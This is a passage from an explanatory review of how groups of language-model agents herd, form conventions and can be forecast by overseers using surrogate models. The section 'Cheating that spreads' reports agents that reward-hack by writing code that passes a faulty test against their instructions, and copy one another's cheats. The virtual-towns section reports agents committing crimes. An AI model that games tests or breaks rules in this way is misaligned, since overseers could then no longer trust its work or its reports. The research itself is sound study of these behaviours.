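(1 − c)(p − x)/(n + 1).

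The share therefore moves towards p whenever c is below 1, but each step is smaller than the last, and the expected gap between them shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(1 − c)). If agents copy half the time, a lead after 30 choices is expected to halve by choice 120. If they copy nine times out of ten, it is expected to halve only by about choice 31,000, whereas the worlds in the experiment ended after at most 2,880 recommendations. Real agents may also favour popular songs more than in proportion to their popularity, in which case an early lead may never disappear.

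### Comparing models and people

On average, the eight models that answer without reasoning first were more than twice as unpredictable as people. The five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were only slightly more unpredictable than people. When the titles were sorted, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

The tasks differed in ways that limit this comparison. People heard songs, while the models read lyrics. People downloaded songs for themselves and sampled as many as they liked, but the models made recommendations and had to examine exactly four. When songs weren't sorted by popularity, people in the first Music Lab experiment saw a grid and the models saw a list. As Hashemi and colleagues say, only a human experiment with the same materials could show whether the models copy more than people do.

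The models' independent choices were more concentrated on a few favourites than people's were, so the lyrics did give the models shared preferences they could have followed instead of copying. People were also more inclined than the models to pick songs near the top of a list, whatever the songs were. Some of people's apparent copying in the sorted worlds was therefore probably a response to position, so the comparison probably understates how much more the models copied.

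The comparison among models is more reliable because all 13 did the same task. Unpredictability relative to the independent world fell as scores on a general capability index rose, with a rank correlation of about −0.7 whether or not titles were sorted. The more capable models were mostly the reasoning models, so either capability or reasoning could explain the drop. Hashemi and colleagues expect models to copy less on simple tasks like this as they improve. They caution that their agents saw only counts, and that arguments, incentives or social pressure could have a stronger influence on harder tasks.

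### Shared conventions

When agents gain by making the same choice, copying can lead to complete agreement. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 agents that met in random pairs. In each meeting, each agent picked one of ten letters as a name, gaining 100 points if the two picks matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent was shown its last five meetings but not told that it belonged to a group.

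Groups of each of the four models tested, from the Llama and Claude families, settled on a single name. Three of the models did so within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The winning name varied from run to run, though some names won more often than others. As with the songs, anyone could safely predict a single winner well before they could tell which option it would be.

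Limiting the choice to two names, Q and M, let the researchers trace how a preference developed. In their first meeting, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After a match they almost always kept the name, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. By the third meeting they favoured M, because they didn't treat the two names alike. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 85% of the time. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents without any history would not have revealed this preference.

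An established convention normally lasted indefinitely, so it was easy to forecast. Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other name, and looked for the smallest share of them that would make everyone else switch. This share ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. The lowest figure came from Llama 3 agents in groups of 48, where 2% is a single agent. Those agents also remembered only three meetings instead of five, so the set-up may explain part of the difference. One group of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned its weaker convention without any committed agents.

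Human experiments of a similar design support a threshold of about 25%. An overseer who assumed the same figure for language models could set it much too high or much too low. The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and their thresholds vary so widely that they give little basis for estimating a newer model's.

### Cheating that spreads

Copying can also spread behaviour that the agents' instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agent could submit honest code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. The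 instructions prohibited cheating in this way.

Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams that shared a record of each member's code, with code that passed the tests marked as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This contrast may exaggerate the effect of copying, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead others to cheat too. A more controlled experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. When the record contained no cheats, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents. A single accepted cheat raised Luna's share to 96%, GPT-4.1's to 86% and Terra's to 58%. Luna's rate with no cheats in the record was probably high because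 of a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading, because other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, as long as the cheat hadn't been accepted. In one experiment, they cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18.

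Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. When they posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

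Not all of this was copying. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the agents in a network cheated, or about 21, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Vaid notes that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. A separate experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can prompt cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14% of them cheated, while none did when the record was empty.

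The problem agents worked on affected cheating at least as much as their neighbours did. In the networks that worked on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule even though one planted agent kept cheating. So most agents with cheating neighbours were working on the problem that encouraged cheating, and this accounts for part of the gap between 44% and 2%. An overseer who had tested a network only on the second problem would have predicted that cheating would not spread.

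These percentages are averages, so they show how far cheating spread but not how much the result would vary between runs of the same network.

### Five virtual towns

In a 15-day experiment, the company Emergence AI placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources. The agents could talk, trade, vote on laws, steal and set fire to buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy. Fortune (2026) reported "wildly different outcomes", including a largely stable democracy without crime in one town, and 183 crimes and the deaths of all ten agents within four days in another.

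These results do not by themselves show that a society of AI agents is unpredictable, because the towns were not repeated runs of the same setup. Each town used a different model or, in one case, a mixture of all four, according to the developers' own report, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none |
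| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | rose steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | rose quickly until the agents died out |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | rose quickly, then levelled off |

The differences between the towns therefore show how much the choice of model matters. Measuring unpredictability would require comparing several towns that all ran on the same model, as Hashemi and colleagues did with their parallel worlds. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times, and the broad outcome was the same each time, although the exact numbers varied. This suggests that anyone who had seen one Grok town could have forecast the broad outcome of the next. The published results show only one representative run of each set-up, so they don't show how much the crime totals or dates of death varied.

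Akkil and colleagues also observe that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and suggest that early data could be used to forecast where such a society is heading. This is plausible but needs testing on new runs. The Grok town reached its final outcome within the first week, so there was nothing left to forecast. Extrapolating the early crime rate would have worked fairly well for the Gemini town, where crimes accumulated at a nearly constant rate. It would have predicted far too many crimes for the mixed town, where crime later stopped rising, a change that could not have been foreseen from the early figures alone.

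## Predicting a group of language models from its members

In the song experiment, tests of agents on their own often predicted a connected group's choices poorly, because agents in a group also react to one another's choices. A tester can include those choices in the test. A language model without memory treats every query as the first, so a tester can ask it the same question 200 times and get 200 independent answers, which is impossible with a person. Researchers have used this to measure how an agent responds to each situation it might meet in a group, and then to forecast what the group will do. These forecasts have been very accurate under narrow conditions.

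### Measuring one agent's response

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied how a post spreads through a simulated social network of 1,000 agents. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start. Each agent that had not yet shared it decided whether to do so every time more of the accounts it followed had shared it. The agent saw the post and a sentence stating that m of the k accounts it followed supported it, and answered yes or no. Sharing was permanent. The process ended when a round brought no new shares.

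The four posts were short political statements about migration, the police and guns. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, with the same fixed prompt and no memory of earlier decisions, so an agent's answer could depend only on the post, m and k.

To predict the outcome, Baumann and Starnini first measured f(m,k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. For each post and each combination of m and k, they queried the model 200 times and counted the yes answers. They did this for 147 values of k, up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

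An agent may get several chances to decide. The probability that it has shared by the time m of its contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)] × [1 − f(2,k)] × … × [1 − f(m,k)].

Suppose an agent with three contacts shares with probability 0.2 when one of them has shared and, if it still hasn't shared, with probability 0.5 when a second one does. The chance that it has shared after the second contact does is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

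### From one agent to a thousand

The next step uses mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular contacts with average ones. Let ρ₀ be the fraction of agents that share at the start and q the probability that a given contact has shared by the end. If everyone has three contacts, then

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀)[2q(1 − q)F(1,3) + q²F(2,3)].

A contact has shared either because it did so at the start or because its other two contacts persuaded it. The chance that exactly one of those two has shared is 2q(1 − q), and the chance that both have is q². To solve the equation, a forecaster puts q = 0 into the right-hand side, puts the result back in, and repeats until q stops changing.

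About 10% of agents end up sharing the post if 5% share it at the start, the probabilities are those from the example, and an agent has a 0.9 chance of sharing when its third contact does. If the probability of sharing after one contact has shared is 0.82 instead of 0.2, 96% end up sharing it. Each new sharer exposes two more contacts to the post. On average, 0.4 of them share it when the probability is 0.2, so the cascade dies out, while 1.64 share it when the probability is 0.82, so the cascade grows.

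The measured f(1,3) was 0.82 for the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" and at most 0.23 for the other three posts. In the sparsest network, where agents had two contacts on average, only the gun post spread suddenly, reaching 73% of agents when about 1.6% shared it at the start.

Agents in a realistic network have different numbers of contacts, so the full equation averages over those numbers. Baumann and Starnini compared its forecasts with simulations in which the language model made every decision. They used three kinds of network and ran 100 cascades for each starting fraction. The forecasts closely matched the average final reach and the starting fraction at which a cascade tips and reaches at least half the network. Two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

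The published standard errors also show how well one could forecast a single cascade. The median standard error of the 100-run average was 0.001, so single cascades with the same settings typically differed by about one percentage point. Near a tipping point, the standard error rose to as much as 0.04, and single cascades differed by about 40 points, because some took off and others died out. An overseer could forecast only the probability of each outcome in that region.

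Baumann and Starnini point out that close agreement is expected. The agents see only the post, m and k, so a complete table of f describes them fully. How badly the forecasts fail when the table leaves something out is more informative.

### Why the fraction of contacts isn't enough

An agent's probability of sharing a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the fraction of them who had shared it. The measured probability was at most 0.01 when 2 of 10 contacts had shared, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share when about 30% of their contacts had, while agents with 152 contacts did so at about 10%. Many models of social contagion assume that people respond only to the fraction, so they would predict the same behavior for 2 of 10 contacts as for 20 of 100.

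To test the effect of ignoring differences in the number of contacts, Baumann and Starnini averaged the response curves over all the numbers of contacts in a network and gave every agent the average curve. In the network with the most unequal numbers, only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but the curves for those numbers made up 94% of the average. This made agents in the simplified forecast too easily persuaded. That forecast had the posts spreading throughout the network from almost no initial sharers, whereas the forecast from the full table put the tipping point at 4% to 13%.

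For the gun post in the sparsest network, the simplified forecast instead missed the cascade and underestimated its reach by up to 50 percentage points. The direction of the error depends on the post, so no correction based on the network alone can fix it.

An overseer who has measured the full table can forecast a cascade on any network the table covers without querying the model again. But they have to know how many contacts the agents have, and real social networks are rarely known in full and keep changing. The table also grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, so covering agents with up to 310 contacts instead of 155 would take about four times as many queries.

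### Will the group agree?

A single response curve can be enough to predict a group if every agent sees the whole group. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents a choice between two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. They had no memory and no instruction to agree.

Let y be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports the second option to +1 if everyone supports the first. In nine of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

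P(y) = ½[1 + tanh(βy)],

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. For small values, tanh(βy) is almost equal to βy. If β is 1 and 55% of agents support an option, the next agent therefore picks it about 55% of the time, and the majority just reproduces itself. Below 1 majorities melt away, and above 1 they grow until y = tanh(βy). With β at 1.5, growth stops when about 93% of agents agree.

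Full agreement then depends on the remaining dissenters switching by chance. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that this happens quickly only if β is above about ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents. The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Below it, the expected time to full agreement grows exponentially with N.

In most models β fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became practically impossible. The estimated limits were about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't reach its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. An overseer could use β to forecast whether a group will agree and roughly how long it will take. The formula can't predict which option will win, because it treats both options alike and the groups began evenly split.

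In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and traced the size limit to how well a model reads a long list. When GPT-4o was told how many agents supported each option, its majority force no longer fell as the group grew. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 read the list so well that they had no detectable limit. A forecast of agreement can therefore become outdated when a developer replaces the model or displays the same choices differently.

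### Agents with a short memory

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) made such forecasts for agents with a memory and a simple goal. The agents played a two-word version of the naming game described earlier, with the same points for matching and the same memory of five meetings.

With two words and up to five remembered meetings, there are only 1,365 possible histories. The researchers recorded in a table how likely each model was to choose each word after each history. They could then use the table to simulate groups of any size, and the results closely matched those from querying the models directly.

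Larger groups were usually easier to predict. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups grew. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Mean-field equations predicted these outcomes, and also predicted that large groups of Llama agents would often fail to agree on two of the word pairs.

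Group size has a different effect here than in the urn because an agent sees only its own last five meetings, however large the group is. Chance results in early meetings therefore tend to average out over many separate pairs. In the urn, every new agent copies from the whole accumulated record, so early choices keep their influence.

Agents' first choices didn't predict which word their group would settle on. Agents of all four models had nearly the same preference before their first meeting, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

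Such a table soon becomes too large to measure. If the agents remembered ten meetings instead of five, it would need about 1.4 million histories. With five meetings but ten words, as in the earlier version of the game, it would need about ten billion.

### Predicting individuals and predicting groups

When agents write to one another freely, researchers can't list every possible situation, so they fit a surrogate model, a statistical model that approximates the agents using less computation. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) recorded 9,600 discussions among 32 agents with different personas. Each discussion lasted eight rounds and was about either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement. Agents read their contacts' latest messages, which were marked as friendly or unfriendly, but had no memory of earlier rounds.

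The surrogate ignores the wording and keeps only each agent's current answer, +1 or −1. It gives the probability that an agent's next answer is +1 as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), with h = a₊S₊ + a₋S₋ + g.

S₊ is the sum of the answers from the agent's friendly contacts, S₋ is the sum from its unfriendly contacts, and g is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. The researchers fitted the weights a₊ and a₋ to recorded changes of opinion.

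The scoring gave changed and unchanged opinions equal weight, so a rule that always predicts no change scores 50% one round ahead. The surrogate scored 75% to 86% one round ahead, and 61% to 77% when it started from the opening answers and generated all eight rounds itself. It did about as well on groups of 64 agents that were half GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

El and colleagues also forecast how often an initial majority would survive, dissolve or be overturned. On average, the predicted shares were within about three percentage points of the actual shares for mathematics and five for politics. But four repeats of the same discussion often ended differently, so even a very good model couldn't have reliably predicted how a particular discussion would end.

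*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) used 9,455 of these recorded discussions to test whether a surrogate that predicts individuals better also predicts the group better. It often does. Adding the opinions of an agent's contacts improved predictions of individuals in all 16 comparisons. On new questions, it also reduced the average error in predicting the group's mean opinion by 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding past opinions slightly improved predictions of individuals but had no detectable effect on predictions of the group.

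In one case, the ranking reversed completely. The table shows surrogates for Llama agents discussing new political statements on unfamiliar networks. Log loss penalizes a surrogate for assigning a low probability to what an individual agent did next.

| What the surrogate knows about others | Log loss for individuals | Error in the group's mean opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.224 | 0.17 |
| The group's average | 0.183 | 0.42 |
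| The opinions of the agent's contacts | 0.145 | 0.53 |

Itkin chose this case for its clear reversal, so it isn't typical. The reversal can happen because a surrogate that forecasts the group has to use its own earlier predictions in place of the real opinions. Its errors can therefore accumulate, like those of a simulated car in a closed-loop test, whereas a surrogate that ignores other agents can't spread errors this way.

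### Forecasts after a few observed rounds

Itkin also compared forecasts of rounds four to six based only on the opening opinions with forecasts made after observing the first three rounds. The test used 24 new statements and groups of 16 and 64 agents, and Itkin fixed the methods before collecting any responses. For Qwen agents, including past opinions clearly improved the forecasts only when the surrogate was given the first three rounds.

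A much simpler model that ignores the network did better still. From the first three rounds, it estimates only how likely an agent is to agree in the next round if it agrees now and if it disagrees now. Suppose these probabilities are 95% and 30%. If half the group agrees now, the share after one round is 0.95 × 50% + 0.30 × 50% = 62.5%. It rises to 71% and then 76% over the next two rounds, and eventually approaches 86%.

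For the Qwen groups, this model's typical error in the mean opinion was about 0.12, compared with about 0.38 for a network surrogate adjusted to the same three rounds. For Gemma, neither method had a robust advantage. At least for the Qwen groups, predicting the mean opinion from a few observed rounds did not require a detailed model of who influences whom.

### How small errors add up

Itkin also derives a limit on how wrong a group forecast can be when the surrogate's errors about individuals are small. Let ε be the average error per agent per round, measured in nats by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. If an agent's true chance of agreeing is 50%, a forecast of about 52% has an error of only 0.001 nats.

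Suppose that the agents choose independently once the previous rounds are known. The errors of N agents over T rounds then add up to NTε. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the error in the expected value of any quantity with range R is at most

R√(NTε/2).

For 32 agents, eight rounds and an ε of 0.001, NTε is 0.256, and the square root of half that is 0.358. A mean opinion runs from −1 to 1, so R is 2 and the error can be as large as 0.72. If the forecast is 0.3, meaning that 65% of the group agrees, the true average could be below −0.4, meaning that fewer than 30% do.

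To guarantee an error below 0.1, the surrogate would need an ε of about 0.00002, fifty times smaller. Setting the bound equal to a tolerance Δ gives a guaranteed forecast horizon of

T = Δ²/(2Nε)

rounds for the mean opinion. With 32 agents, an ε of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.25, that is about one round. Doubling the number of agents halves it. If agents' choices are also correlated in ways that the surrogate doesn't capture, the bound becomes looser still.

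This is the worst case, and the real error may be far smaller. For example, if every agent had a 50% chance of agreeing regardless of what the others did, a surrogate that always predicted 52% would still be wrong about the mean opinion by only 0.04 after eight rounds.

When a forecast picks up new errors at every step, its total error depends on whether the system shrinks or enlarges the earlier ones. Itkin's *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* applies this rule to surrogates. If each round adds an error of 0.04 and shrinks existing errors to 65% of their size, as in the example with two probabilities, the total never exceeds about 0.11. If each round instead enlarges existing errors by half, the total can reach almost 2, the full range of the mean opinion, after eight rounds. An overseer therefore needs to test a surrogate on whole group histories that the surrogate generates, as well as on single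 decisions.

### When a cheap surrogate is enough

The surrogates in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* have 2 to 12 parameters, which Itkin fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand decisions by a language model. Three thousand decisions by DeepSeek cost $0.44. Whether such a simple surrogate can reproduce a large group depends mainly on what information the agents receive.

If all the agents react to the same figure, such as an inflation rate or a site-wide ranking, their individual randomness averages out. The surrogate's error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so a group a hundred times as large has a tenth of the error. Information shared only within communities is harder to handle, because members of a community can all make the same mistake. Suppose each agent misjudges a figure by about 10 points. The average of 10,000 agents is off by about 0.1 points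 if their mistakes are independent. If they are instead split into 25 equal communities, and the members of each community share a mistake, the average is off by about 2 points, and adding agents to those communities doesn't reduce the error.

Itkin tested this using response formulas fitted to 13 sets of decisions by models from five developers. In 12 of the sets, the error shrank with group size when everyone saw the same signal, but levelled off when each community saw its own signal. Modelling each community separately reduced that error. A social media site could therefore make the same agents harder to forecast with a single average by switching from one common ranking to a separate feed for each community.

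Simple averages also fail when agents respond to a signal in a strongly nonlinear way. Suppose an agent's chance of acting is the square of the signal it sees. Two agents who see 0.2 and 0.8 have chances of 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34, but an agent who saw the average signal of 0.5 would have a chance of only 0.25. Decisions about whether to work had this problem in Itkin's simulated economy, and the surrogate's error stayed at 0.018 as the group grew from 100 to 3,200 agents.

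The large groups in these tests consisted of fitted formulas rather than language models. The tests therefore show when one average can replace many agents, but not how well the formulas would reproduce the behavior of thousands of language models interacting directly.

### Memory, tools and goals

None of these studies tested its forecasts on agents that combined a long memory, tools and open-ended goals. Flint and colleagues came closest, with agents that remembered five meetings and had a score to maximise. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the agreement experiments show that "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

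*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* makes rougher comparisons with published simulations of more complex agents. In one simulation, commuters remembered past travel times and tried to choose the faster of two routes. A two-parameter rule fitted to DeepSeek's choices produced average travel times 4.7% above equilibrium, and the original simulation had reported results within 10% of equilibrium for most models. This suggests that group outcomes can sometimes be forecast even when agents have memory and a goal, at least when the goal is simple and the agents affect one another only through congestion.

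Another comparison used Smallville, a simulated town whose 25 agents remember their conversations. In the original run, news of a Valentine's Day party reached 13 agents and five attended. Itkin's surrogate predicted 11.4 and 4.5. But the close match is weak evidence, because Itkin didn't know which agents knew each other, and the predicted number who heard the news ranged from about 7 to 19 depending on how many acquaintances Itkin assumed each agent had.

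In a simulated stock market, traders fitted to the original agents followed trends and copied one another as those agents had, but they didn't produce the original simulation's large price swings. The swings appeared only when Itkin increased how strongly trades moved the price. A forecaster would have to measure that effect as well as the traders' behaviour.

The sellers in the vending-machine game were harder to describe than any of these agents. They could set any price, write whatever they liked to their rivals and draw on months of events, so no table could list every situation they might face. For more complex agents, Baumann and Starnini suggest adding personas and then past events to the measured response until the forecast matches the full simulation. Any remaining gap shows how much of the group's behaviour cannot be predicted from that description of its members.

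## How far ahead an agent should plan among other agents

An overseer outside a group can use a surrogate model to forecast the group's behavior, and an agent inside it can use a similar model to simulate several plans and choose among them. Simulating further ahead shows more of each plan's consequences, but the later steps of the forecast are the least accurate. An agent's best planning horizon, or how many steps ahead it simulates before acting, can therefore be much shorter than the period over which its results count.

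### Planning with a learned model

Suppose a vending-machine agent has used data from past days to learn a model of how a rival's price responds to the agent's price. To judge a plan, it enters today's prices into the model to predict the rival's price and its own profit for tomorrow. It then enters the predicted prices to predict the day after, and so on. It adds up the profits, does the same for other plans, and starts on the plan with the highest total.

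Errors in one simulated day carry over to the next. If the model predicts that a rival will charge $2.00 and the rival would actually charge $1.90, the second simulated day starts from the wrong price.

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the damage. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as one today. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the effective horizon H: 10 steps if γ is 0.9 and 100 steps if it is 0.99. Suppose the model knows the rewards but misplaces at most a share ε of the probability of what happens next. Its estimate of any plan's total reward is then wrong by at most

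γε/(1 − γ)² = γεH².

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this limit grows with the square of the horizon. Over a longer horizon, the model can make more mistakes, and each mistake can affect more of the later rewards.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the limit is too pessimistic for long horizons, because it keeps adding new errors even after the simulation has gone completely wrong. They instead tracked how much the true and simulated probabilities still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^t, which gives a maximum error of

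1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With ε at 1%, the two limits are:

| Effective horizon | Largest possible total reward | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 20 steps | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 200 steps | 200 | 398 | 133 |

Actual errors can be as large as those in the last column. Suppose a price agreement earns the agent 1 a day. In the agent's model the agreement lasts forever, but in fact it has a 1% chance each day of collapsing for good, after which it earns nothing. With an effective horizon of 100 days, the agent values the agreement at 100, although it is worth only about 50.

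An agent that chooses the wrong plan can lose twice the error in its value estimates, because it may overrate the plan it picks and underrate the one it rejects. At a horizon of 100 steps, an agent whose model is 99% right about each step could, in the worst case, lose almost all the value it could have gained.

### When a shorter horizon gives better decisions

These limits apply to a model whose error is known. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate their model from limited data. They showed that these agents can make better decisions by planning fewer steps ahead, even when computing time is unlimited.

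The proposed explanation is overfitting. An agent that considers only the immediate reward has one best plan, whatever its model predicts about the future. As the horizon grows, more plans could be best, depending on those predictions. With ten situations and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans can be optimal at a long enough horizon. The more candidates there are, the more likely one is to look best by luck.

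For example, suppose a seller can either hold its price and earn $3 today, or give up today's profit to make one of ten special offers, which earns $20 tomorrow if the rival doesn't respond. Nine of the offers have a 5% chance of getting no response, so each is worth $1 on average. The tenth has a 20% chance and is worth $4. A seller that considers only today's profit always holds its price, while one that also considers tomorrow's picks the offer with the best track record, or holds its price if no offer's record makes it look better.

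| Past trials of each offer | Average profit, planning one day | Average profit, planning two days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | $2.49 |
| 10 | $3.00 | $2.85 |
| 100 | $3.00 | $3.87 |

With little data, the seller that looks further ahead often chooses a bad offer that happened to work, but it usually finds the good one after 100 trials.

Jiang and colleagues proved a bound with the same trade-off. If H* is the effective horizon over which results count, H is the one the agent plans with, and rewards are at most 1, then the loss is, with high probability, no more than

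(H* − H) + 2H²√(L/2n).

Here n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each situation, and L grows slowly with the number of situations, actions and candidate plans. The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and the second is the loss from relying on a poor model. If L is fixed at its largest value, the sum is smallest when the planning horizon H is ¼√(2n/L), so doubling H takes four times as much data. For ten situations, two actions and 95% confidence, L is about 13.6. The bound is then smallest at a horizon of about 10 steps when n is 10,000, and 96 steps when n is a million. These numbers describe a worst case, so they are less informative than the trade-off itself.

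Jiang and colleagues also tested 1,000 randomly generated problems in which results counted over an effective horizon of 100 steps. The agents learned from between 5 and 50 records of ten steps each. The best planning horizon averaged less than three steps, and it grew with more data. But planning only a few steps ahead did little harm in these problems, because each action led at random to one of five situations and its effects soon faded. Such short planning would do more harm in a market where one price cut can start a price war that lasts for months.

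A shorter horizon can also help when the model is accurate but the agent has little time to search it. In a simulated task of collecting rock samples, an intermediate search depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated sequences rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

The best planning horizon varied with the amount of data. An agent can choose a horizon by planning with some of its data and scoring the plans on the rest. In the random problems, this method did almost as well as the best fixed horizon at each data size.

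Newer systems show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon of a trained agent on four simulated control tasks without changing its model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, the agent performed 9% to 86% worse on three of the four tasks than at the standard six steps, and planning took three to five times as long.

Those tasks had no other agents. When other agents are present, an agent usually can't see their plans or private information. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found that planning less far ahead may be especially useful when an agent sees only part of its situation. The behavior of the simulated swarms that competed for a resource is consistent with this. The further ahead their members tried to predict, the more their predictions failed and the less they consumed.

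### When the model of other agents expires

In a fixed environment, an agent can keep collecting data and gradually plan further ahead. Adaptive agents limit this because they abandon the behaviour that older data describes. The seller in the example would need 1,000 trials to test ten offers 100 times each, and the rival could learn to respond long before the trials were finished.

Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each day of changing its pricing rule. After two weeks, there is about an even chance that the agent's model of the rival still holds. In the worst case, where the model is useless after a change, this risk acts like additional discounting. An agent with a daily discount factor γ of 0.99 has an effective horizon of about 100 days. It should then use a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94 for its predictions, which shortens that horizon to about 17 days.

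Frequent re-planning from new observations reduces the harm from this, as it did for the simulated self-driving cars. *HaM-World*'s agent carries out only the first action of each plan before planning again. But re-planning can't undo an action already taken. If a price cut destroys a rival's trust, the agent will observe the damage the next day but may have no way to repair it.

### Treating others as learners

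An agent can also try to predict how others will change. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA that looks one learning step ahead. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine two agents' behaviour, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent's behaviour were fixed. A LOLA agent instead increases

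V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the step the other agent would take to improve its own payoff, and η is the size of that step. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent accounts for how its behaviour will influence what the other learns.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Pairs of ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −1.98. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and they learned tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move) in 81% of runs, compared with 21% for ordinary pairs.

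In repeated matching pennies, pairs of LOLA agents, which anticipate each other's learning, reached the equilibrium in 99% of runs, while ordinary learners never settled there. The LOLA pairs' long-run behaviour was therefore easier to forecast, although each move was still as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Those agents knew each other's exact parameters, which competitors rarely would. In a harder game, two agents collected coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, not far above the 50% expected from taking coins indiscriminately.

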